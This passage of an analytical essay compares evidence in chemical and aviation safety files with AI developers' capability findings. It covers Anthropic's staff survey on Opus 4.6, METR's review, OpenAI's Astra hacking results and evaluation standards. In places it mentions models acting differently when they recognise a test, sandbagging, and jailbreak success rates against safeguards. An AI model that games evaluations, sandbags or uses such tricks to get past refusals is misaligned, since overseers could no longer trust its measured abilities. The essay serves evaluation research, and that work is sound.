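Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for how laboratories conduct and document safety tests of chemicals and drugs. It covers matters such as staff training, equipment, written protocols, inspections and the storage of raw data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced it in 1978, during an investigation of commercial laboratories that led to fraud convictions at one of the largest, Industrial Bio-Test. Regulators asked 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of that laboratory's tests, and the scandal cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States.

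Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used to make plastics and the linings of food cans, acts weakly like the hormone oestrogen. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had declared it safe at the levels people are exposed to, relying mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) objected that the agencies had set aside hundreds of academic studies, many of which found harm in animals at low doses, mainly because those studies had not followed GLP. They argued that GLP shows how well a laboratory keeps its records but not whether its tests are sensitive enough to find the harm.

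Myers and colleagues' best evidence came from positive controls, which are runs of a test on something known to produce the effect. If the test misses the effect there, a clean result on another substance means little. Two of the GLP studies gave some mice DES, a synthetic oestrogen, and found no effect. A government panel later rejected both studies as unusable. Myers and colleagues also criticised a third GLP study for using a breed of rat that responded to another synthetic oestrogen only at doses of at least 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill.

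Tyl, the lead scientist on several of the criticised studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). On the DES result, she argued that no other laboratory had reproduced the low-dose effect that the mice were supposed to show. If that effect was never real, its absence is not evidence against the test. This is a serious objection to any positive control, because a control can expose an insensitive test only if people already agree that the control works.

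Tyl's later mouse study had a positive control that did produce effects, but Myers and colleagues complained that its dose of natural oestrogen, roughly 100 micrograms per kilogram a day, was far too high. Tyl answered that she had chosen this dose to show the full range of effects, and that her earlier experiments had detected one effect at a tenth of it. Her defence is fair but limited, because Myers and colleagues also estimate that BPA is typically about 1,000 times weaker than oestrogen when it acts through the best-known pathway. If so, a test that responds to 10 micrograms of oestrogen would need about 10,000 micrograms of BPA to respond in the same way, while people take in less than half a microgram per kilogram a day from food.

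The two sides also argued about the weight of mouse prostates. Those of Tyl's untreated mice averaged over 70 milligrams, while other laboratories had reported about 40 for the same breed, and Myers and colleagues suspected that her staff had weighed other tissue along with the prostate. Tyl replied that prostates grow with age and that those of her mice were within the published range. However, in the figures she collected from other laboratories for comparison, the only heavier prostates came from mice 77 weeks old, about four times the age of hers. The age of her mice was also in dispute, which is the kind of confusion GLP exists partly to prevent. *Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2009) reports that the published study gave it as about 14 weeks and that Tyl later said six months at one hearing and five at another. A correction to her reply gives 16 to 19 weeks.

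Tyl had stronger arguments about the academic studies. One influential finding of enlarged prostates rested on six or seven male mice per group, while her mouse study used 28 animals of each sex per group. Many academic researchers had injected BPA or implanted it under the skin. People mostly swallow it, and the gut and liver then inactivate more than 95% of it before it reaches the bloodstream. Several low-dose findings had also failed to replicate. Vom Saal and Myers (2010) replied in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* that more than 200 government-funded animal studies had found low-dose effects, while every industry-funded study had found none. Readers should be suspicious of results that divide so closely by funding, though the division doesn't show which side is wrong.

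The most useful defence of GLP came from industry associations. In *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009) emphasised that regulators can audit the raw data from a GLP study, which they can rarely do for a journal article. They also argued that most of the required test methods have known sensitivity because many laboratories have tested them in validation programmes. If so, the evidence of sensitivity comes from measurements made in those programmes, and GLP compliance shows only that a laboratory carried out the validated method properly. Becker and colleagues agree that regulators should not use GLP as their sole criterion, and Myers and colleagues do not want to abandon it for industry-funded studies. The remaining disagreement is mostly about coverage, since a method validated for organ weights and fertility may still miss changes in the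 brain.

### What CLARITY-BPA found

American government agencies tried to settle the matter with a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA, which began its animal study in 2012. An FDA laboratory ran a two-year "core study" of rats under GLP, and 14 university teams looked for other effects in animals and tissues from the same experiment. The university researchers did not know which dose each animal had received. The core study used five doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day, and two doses of a synthetic oestrogen as positive controls.

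Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025) quote the core study's conclusions in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*. Below the highest dose, differences between treated and untreated rats showed no clear pattern. At the highest dose, BPA may have affected the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland. Badding and colleagues, who work for a consulting firm and a plastics manufacturer, argue that those effects were not harmful.

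The positive control worked, with female rats showing clear effects from 0.5 micrograms of synthetic oestrogen, a hundredth of the dose that critics had said the earlier rats needed. This shows that a GLP study can be sensitive to oestrogens when its designers set out to demonstrate it, but it doesn't vindicate the earlier study, because the rats came from a different breeding colony. If BPA is 1,000 times weaker than the synthetic oestrogen, the control also corresponds to about 500 micrograms of BPA and provides little evidence of sensitivity at the three lowest doses.

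People still interpret the results in opposite ways. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a 2023 commentary, emphasises that both the core study and the university studies found effects at the lowest dose, in organs including the brain, ovary and heart. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* (2021) finds no consistent low-dose effects in the core study. Both can be true of the same data. Even with no real effect, about five in 100 comparisons should look significant at the usual 5% threshold, so scattered differences may be noise. But Myers and colleagues cite evidence that hormones can have opposite effects at low and high doses, in which case a real effect need not grow steadily with the dose.

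Regulators also disagree. In 2023 EFSA set a tolerable intake for bisphenol A of 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight a day, far below what many people consume, while agencies in North America, Australia and Asia consider current exposure safe. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (2024), a German review, counts five official limits since 2006 that differ by a factor of 250,000. It criticises EFSA for basing its limit on an increase in one type of immune cell in mice, because nobody understands well enough what that increase means for health. CLARITY-BPA therefore partly answered the question about sensitivity, but not which effects a safety test should look for.

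### Organisational causes

Avoiding bad news was a stronger reason for the missing evidence than saving money. A proper analysis of hazard H73 might have grounded a fleet that the armed forces needed in Afghanistan, and a certifier that finds fault with a product may lose a customer. The cost of testing explains the cases only loosely. The Nimrod safety case was expensive and Tyl's rat study used more than 8,000 animals, while analysing the gel from a few PIP implants would have cost little.

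One of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations was trying to cut costs by 20% over five years, and the Nimrod Review concluded that safety suffered as managers turned their attention to financial targets and reorganisation. The Nimrod project team had a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision. Someone in that position can collect documents and arrange meetings, but may find it hard to tell a manufacturer that its work isn't good enough.

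Dividing approval among parties made things worse because each could rely on the others. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If two sign because the first did, they will miss it half the time, but the document will still have three signatures. The Nimrod project team relied on BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and QinetiQ relied on reports it had not read. In the PIP case, surgeons could rely on the certificate, while the certifier relied on the manufacturer's quality system.

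Reviewers also tend to check what is in the file. An auditor can compare a signature with a staff list, but an experiment that nobody ran leaves no record to inspect. The BPA regulators similarly gave more weight to GLP studies partly because they could audit them, which makes sense when fraud is the main worry. But it also meant favouring evidence they could check for honesty over evidence that might have been more sensitive. Haddon-Cave cites a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly that an organisation needs people who can challenge a safety case as well as people who can write one, and often lacks the challengers.

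Perhaps the most important cause is that nobody had to name a result that would count against the claim. Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, which argued that an aircraft was safe without examining how it might be unsafe. According to Myers and colleagues, the published articles on the two BPA studies where DES had no effect did not acknowledge that DES, their positive control, had failed. If the researchers had written down beforehand that a failed control would invalidate the experiment, they could hardly have left the failure out.

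### How AI evaluation differs

Careful reading would have helped more with the Nimrod than it would with many AI evaluations. The Nimrod's file listed the hazard by number, so a careful reader could have stopped the approval without inspecting the aircraft. An inspector who opened the relevant bay could also have seen the fuel couplings close to a hot pipe. The invented AI company's file has no open item for its one-minute limit on commands, and nobody can reliably find a hacking ability by looking at a model's weights.

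The PIP problem is easier to solve in AI in one respect. A manufacturer can change the silicone from one batch to the next, so a certifier has to keep taking samples, whereas every copy of a model is identical until the developer changes it. A good test of one copy therefore covers them all, provided that users have the same tools and safeguards as in the test. But for most dangerous capabilities, AI evaluators have no agreed test like the ones chemists use to identify industrial silicone.

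Toxicologists can justify spending years validating a method because they can use it for decades on thousands of chemicals, whereas models may saturate an AI test soon after its designers finish it. Toxicologists can also buy a positive control, such as a chemical that everyone agrees acts like oestrogen. The first model to acquire a dangerous ability has no predecessor to serve as a control, though evaluators can sometimes use human experts instead. A model can also behave differently because it recognises the test, which a chemical cannot do.

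These cases can't show how often records take the place of measurement. Investigators studied the Nimrod and PIP files because something had already gone wrong, and the safety case for an aircraft that has had no accident seldom gets a public inquiry. The same few scandals might become famous whether one safety file in ten has records in place of measurements or one in a thousand. Hindsight also makes the flaws look more obvious than they were, since H73 was one of many open hazards before it killed 14 people. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to pick files at random, including files for products that have never harmed anyone, and run any missing tests.

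## How AI developers have supported findings about dangerous capabilities

Outsiders have closely examined one AI developer's safety file without a disaster prompting them to. The file supports Anthropic's February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic published much of its reasoning, and METR then reviewed it.

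### How Anthropic reached its finding

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports the model's results on a set of research tasks that the company gave it. For each task, Anthropic had chosen a score as a warning line.

| Task | Warning line | Opus 4.6's result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program | 100 times faster | 190 times with standard tools, 427 times with experimental ones |
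| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Improve a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Train a quadruped in a control task | 12 | 21 to 22 |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of tests | 98% of basic tests, 66% of complex ones |
| Small research projects like Anthropic's own | 0.6 | 0.61 |

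Opus 4.6 fell short of the thresholds on the hard forecasting task and on the complex compiler tests, which Anthropic equates to about 40 hours of human work. It crossed every other threshold, and Anthropic judged that most of the tests were saturated. The tests could no longer rule out that a model can replace a researcher, but crossing the thresholds doesn't show that it can, because a researcher also has to manage vague projects for weeks and decide what matters.

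Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's judgment. It asked 16 technical employees whether, within three months and with better tools, Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own field. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reports that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final count as zero out of 16.

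Anthropic had a reason to question those five, since several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But the other eleven could have been inconsistent too. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and an employee who reported a 700% gain but called replacement unlikely would also have been worth questioning. Following up only on the high answers can lower the count but not raise it.

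Choosing whom to survey involved a trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, reports that the company surveyed 18 of the heaviest users, none of whom thought the model could fill the role. This time it deliberately included staff from general research and maintenance, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But Anthropic acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

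The finding also went through several layers of review. One team wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. Those steps could expose a weak argument, but they could not make 16 opinions equivalent to a test of the model. The system card also discloses that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic did not think this had created a significant risk, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

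Anthropic acknowledged that the support had weakened, calling the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placing Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". If Opus 4.6 had in fact crossed the threshold, little would have changed at first. Crossing it required a level of security that the model already had and a written argument that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a report making such an argument anyway. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes", but agreed with the release and thought that every other company's system was worse.

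### METR's review

The survey carried more weight in Anthropic's risk report of the same month. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" in that report, and the only reason it gave was the model's limited capabilities. The report's table of evidence lists the survey alongside the test scores, in a column headed "Claude Opus 4.6 performance". The survey's entry states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but does not mention that five had first answered differently.

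METR started its official review in March 2026 and published it in May. The most damaging objection in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is that, on the most important question, the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, the result would still have been zero out of 16, though few people would call a 40% chance very low.

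The wording may also have steered people towards low answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and its opening line described the survey as a main input on ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording, the sample size and the follow-ups minor problems. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on these five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

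METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 answers of "under 50%" and one missing. One answer in 16 hardly changes the overall result, but the error shows that an outsider with access to the underlying records can find mistakes that a reader of the published summary cannot.

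Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. The risk report treats AI research as an early warning for other fields, on the assumption that models will automate it before fields such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress might accelerate dangerously even though no model had met Anthropic's definition.

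METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) explains that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of public reports, after months of use, that the model had automated any important field. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, because a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic made its decision in February.

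Anthropic's system card mentions many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are observations of the model at work, and a more capable model would have had fewer of them. METR found that the examples and usage data it received privately made the risk look lower, though not by enough on their own. Publishing the number of tasks attempted and failed would have supported the finding better than the survey did.

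The terms of the review affect how much readers can trust it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and METR hopes to limit this power in future to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted the review. It had also allowed METR to tell people throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR expected Anthropic to correct the missing answer and to add that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements in tools, so it also published a second version of the review that assumed these corrections. The second version drops two objections and reaches the same verdict.

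### What a survey of staff measures

The Opus 4.6 survey is a borderline case of records standing in for measurement. Unlike a signature, it could have counted against the claim, and at first five of the 16 answers did. But it measured what employees believed. Suppose Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from its technical staff and none had said yes. The share of all technical staff who would say yes could still be as high as

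1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

at the usual confidence level. Asking a thousand people would shrink that figure, but it would not show whether they were right.

The 16 employees' opinions have some basis, since each may have watched the model succeed and fail at hundreds of real tasks, many of them longer and messier than anything in a benchmark. Their comments were specific: the model lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans, and lost track of large codebases. These comments are useful to anyone who wants to design a harder test.

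METR doubted the employees' accuracy because of its own experiments. In a 2025 trial, it gave 16 experienced open-source developers real tasks from projects they knew well and randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

That result is now out of date as a guide to how useful AI is. METR has since reported that AI tools probably help developers more than they did in early 2025. It also found the effect harder to measure, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. METR still uses surveys, and between February and April 2026 it asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they used AI at work. The trial remains good evidence that people can greatly misjudge AI's effect on their work.

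The developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have thought too highly of Opus 4.6, and a verdict that it fell short would be more reliable than it seemed. But the survey required staff to predict what the model might do with tools that did not yet exist, which is harder than judging how much it was already helping. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who had spent little time with the model. In Anthropic's own test, experimental tools had more than doubled the best speed-up, which an employee who had never used them could not easily have predicted.

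### The same finding for later models

Anthropic has repeatedly reached the same conclusion with a changing mix of evidence. For Claude Mythos Preview, it again used task-based tests and an internal survey, and added examples of the model's shortcomings compared with its own researchers. Readers can judge these examples for themselves, although a company can find embarrassing failures by almost any model or researcher. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 was well below its human engineers and on the expected trend, and that METR's outside testing was consistent with this. Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

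METR's testing gives these findings a kind of support that the Opus 4.6 finding lacked in February. However, METR and Anthropic are not fully independent sources, because METR relied partly on information from Anthropic when it judged Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5. If Anthropic then cites METR's agreement, some of that agreement rests on what Anthropic told METR.

By August, Anthropic was instead focusing on the pace of AI progress. Its new risk report treated a doubling of that pace, compared with before AI began to help, as the point where self-improving AI might become a problem, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. This is closer to METR's worry about acceleration without full automation. Anthropic did not think it had reached that point, but it was less confident than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds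 that the company saw signs that models' ability to do automated research was accelerating.

The August report again described its most concrete tests as beginning to saturate, according to Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, and the company rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. METR's earlier review had found a counting error and a missing argument, so there was good reason to seek another.

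Anthropic still found the later Claude Fable 5.1 well below its researchers and engineers. It judged that the model's effect on the speed of research was in line with existing trends, and again cited METR's testing. A trend is a better basis for this claim than a vote because a company can measure it. But being on trend is only reassuring if the trend itself is safe. If a company's research speeds up by a steady 20% every four months, it will be more than twice as fast within 16 months while staying on trend.

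### Results without an explanation

Opus 4.6 got unusual scrutiny partly because Anthropic had explained its reasoning. Reports from a year earlier often gave outsiders much less to examine. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had ruled out dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that the companies published results, many of them high, without explaining why those results meant the models were safe.

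OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and came close to the maximum score on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why they had not already passed that point. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities and shared results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 had done "generally" better on three simulated networks than its predecessor, which had already broken into two of them.

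Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies did not try hard enough to bring out their models' abilities. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic reached only 0.21 with a version of Claude Sonnet that had scored 0.51 in METR's tests. Other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. When DeepMind recalculated a research score to allow for several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

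Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked these cases, because companies reveal too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The cases therefore can't show how large the typical error is, but they do show that errors can be large enough to reverse a conclusion even when every published number is accurate. Stein-Perlman notes that the Meta model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta had reached the right conclusion from a test that could not support it, much as METR thought Anthropic later did with Opus 4.6.

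In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti published a more systematic study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* It compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For most tests, two of the three analysts scored the report separately, then settled their differences with the third. The team also sent its scores to the companies for comment. McCaslin had helped write the checklist, so the team was judging the reports by its own idea of good practice.

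| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The companies did better together than any one did alone. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others. No report met any of the other seven. None gave a sample question or full details of elicitation, and none specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

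Missing details can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single right answer. When the test's designers required the models to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Reed and colleagues added human scores to DeepMind's chart and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons is skewed in the model's favor, because the humans had taken a harder version of the test.

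A company can set a failing score in advance and still change it later. In a trial reported in the Opus 4.6 system card, experts with access to the model wrote laboratory protocols, and graders counted the critical mistakes. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 mistakes out of 18 would be an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which meant a model had to be more helpful to trigger the warning. Anthropic disclosed the change, and Opus 4.6 passed under either threshold with an average of 6.6. An average of 3 would have failed the original threshold but passed the new one, so it would have mattered whether Anthropic made the change before or after seeing the result.

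STREAM mostly covers the test, but *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers also need to know who ran it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The paper scores 20 evaluation reports, published by developers and outside testers between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average across all topics was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on how they were selected and paid. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background.

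Most of the reports included almost no information about who paid the evaluators or what they could see, which complicates the idea that developers bury readers in procedure. That information would be useful. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic describe what access its survey participants had to the model and for how long, which an audit card would record. Those details would have helped readers decide which of the 16 opinions to take seriously.

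But a high score for disclosure is little evidence of the test's quality. Staufer and colleagues judged only how thoroughly each report covered a topic, so a report that admitted and justified having no outside review could get full marks for review. They do ask evaluators to state their assumptions, including how performance on the test relates to the real world, and a missing positive control should be disclosed there. Reports averaged only 0.56 on assumptions, and eight of the 20 stated none.

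### Treating the threshold as reached

A developer with weak evidence that a model is below a capability threshold can instead act as though the model has crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

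Precaution is often sensible even when the model is probably harmless. If missing a real danger would be *k* times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/*k*. If a miss would be 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 5%. A company cannot use a survey whose lowest answer is "under 50%" to determine whether the chance is above or below 5%, so the survey cannot settle the decision even if every employee is perfectly accurate.

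The precaution has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop the work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that applied such measures to every model would annoy many customers for little benefit. The precaution also depends on suitable safeguards existing. In early 2026, Anthropic had not yet worked out detailed commitments for its next threshold on automated research, the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically, so treating a model as having crossed it might have meant stopping work.

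A developer that assumes a model has a dangerous capability as a precaution must still rule out more serious ones, because there is usually a higher threshold. Anthropic treated Fable 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it did not have to prove otherwise. It still had to decide whether the model could help create new ones. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

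Anthropic declared that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published the sabotage report that a crossing would have required, an approach it compared with its handling of Opus 4. Publishing the report protected the public from some of the consequences of a wrong finding. However, the company then used the same finding in its risk report as the main reason to call the risk very low, where nothing protected against the finding being wrong. It would have been simpler to leave the threshold undecided in both documents and base the argument on the safeguards.

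### How OpenAI showed that Astra had crossed a threshold

OpenAI moved within weeks from a precautionary finding about its Astra model to one based on positive evidence. In August 2026, it announced that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability, the highest in its policy. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

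OpenAI started with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because Astra's training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws that nobody had asked it about.

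Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

Unlike a staff survey, this evidence shows the ability directly, so the test's sensitivity is not in question. OpenAI was also reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers, who could check them. The experts' job titles hardly matter, except for judging how much the experts helped.

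That question matters because the threshold requires a model to work without human help. The threshold also refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's announcement describes attacks on one browser, one operating system and V8. OpenAI therefore still relied on judgement when it concluded that Astra could do the same across many systems, and when it decided that these results added up to Critical. Mistakenly finding that Astra met the threshold would be less dangerous than wrongly ruling it out, because the finding brought in stricter safeguards and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Such a mistake could still do some harm to OpenAI's rivals, since a company that sells cybersecurity tools may gain from announcing that its model is the most capable hacker yet.

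Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous, its argument for release depended on the safeguards, and it again needed evidence that something would *not* happen. In tests with known tricks for getting around a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would get past the refusals with probability

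1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

OpenAI has other defences besides the refusals, including software that monitors for misuse and extra restrictions on risky accounts, so the chance of a successful attack should be lower than that. How much lower depends on whether the tricks that get past the refusals also get past the other defences. To measure that, OpenAI would have to attack all of them together.

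## What laws, standards and audits ask developers to show

Anthropic chose to survey 16 of its staff about Opus 4.6, and OpenAI chose to try Astra on freshly disclosed flaws in V8, though no law required either. But laws, standards and audit schemes now specify some of what a developer must be able to show. For each of them, the question is whether the invented company could comply with only its protocol, ticks and signatures.

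### Certifying the management or validating the test

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation handles AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, consider their effects on people, audit itself and keep improving. A control in the annex calls for it to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and by what criteria. An outside certification body checks that the management system exists and that people follow it.

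The invented company could pass an ISO 42001 audit. It has a documented test (forty exercises), a criterion (any score under ten is safe) and two senior people who signed the result. An auditor might ask where the ten came from, since the standard requires monitoring methods that produce valid results. But the organisation picks the methods, and the standard sets no level of hacking ability that a model must stay below. The certificate therefore confirms that a company manages AI in an orderly way, within a stated scope. It does not certify any particular model, just as approval of PIP's quality system did not certify the silicone. OpenAI's governance framework cites ISO 42001 as one of the standards that inform its approach to frontier risk, which is a reasonable use of it.

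ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories that test things such as drinking water or steel. It too has many rules about records and staff, but it also requires a laboratory to validate any method it has invented, modified or taken outside its intended use. Validating a method means showing that it is good enough for the use the laboratory has in mind. The standard lists ways to do this, including testing a reference sample whose true value is known, varying the test conditions to see whether the result changes, and comparing results with those of other laboratories.

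Two of these would have exposed the fault in the forty exercises. The closest equivalent to a reference sample would have been a team of professional intruders. Changing the conditions would have meant raising the one-minute limit on commands to, say, an hour and checking whether the score changed. Process records alone should not satisfy this standard, because a validation report has to contain experimental results that could have been unfavorable.

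ISO/IEC 17025 has gaps, though. It requires validation only as extensive as the application needs, which leaves much to judgement. A laboratory that uses a recognised standard method as intended only has to show that it can carry out the method. If the AI industry adopted the forty exercises as its standard test, every laboratory could run them without checking again whether they work. Many American crime laboratories were already accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 in 2016, when PCAST found that several of their methods lacked adequate studies.

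Several groups want accreditation for AI evaluators. In a position statement on the EU's rules, interface, a European think tank, asks for a scheme to ensure evaluators' competence, independence and integrity. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to handle accreditation and funding, on the grounds that safety claims "still rely entirely on" evaluations that companies produce or buy from vendors they select. "Entirely" is a slight overstatement, since government bodies such as AISI also test models. A bigger problem is that competence, independence and integrity describe the evaluator, and an evaluator with all three could still use the forty exercises. A scheme modelled on ISO/IEC 17025 would accredit an evaluator for particular tests, and could withdraw the accreditation when a test became saturated.

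### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that these companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk.

The Code's safety and security chapter is stricter about tests than ISO/IEC 42001. It requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (the result is true of the test setting and not produced by bad method) and external validity (the result is a fair guide to what happens outside the test). Elicitation must be at least state of the art, reduce the risk of sandbagging, and match what realistic misusers could manage. The evaluation team must have technical skill, knowledge of the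 subject, and enough computing power and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

A file of CVs and timesheets would meet only the last requirement. The invented company has no argument for external validity, and its one-minute limit breaks the elicitation rule.

The phrase "state of the art" is a weakness because a developer can show that it used the best known techniques by listing them. Buhl and colleagues regard that kind of statement as a claim about process. If those techniques miss an ability, the developer has complied even though its claim is false. The Code also does not specifically require a positive control.

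One small provision may do more good than the general language. The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose the one-minute limit cut off 20 of the forty exercises. The chance that five random transcripts would include none of the 20 is

C(20, 5) / C(40, 5) ≈ 2.4%,

so a reader would almost certainly see a command die after sixty seconds. If the limit affected only two exercises, the chance of seeing it would be about 24%. Somebody at the AI Office still has to read the transcripts and recognise the problem.

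The Code also requires signatories to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a signatory may have a record of its search instead of an outside test.

### California's SB 53

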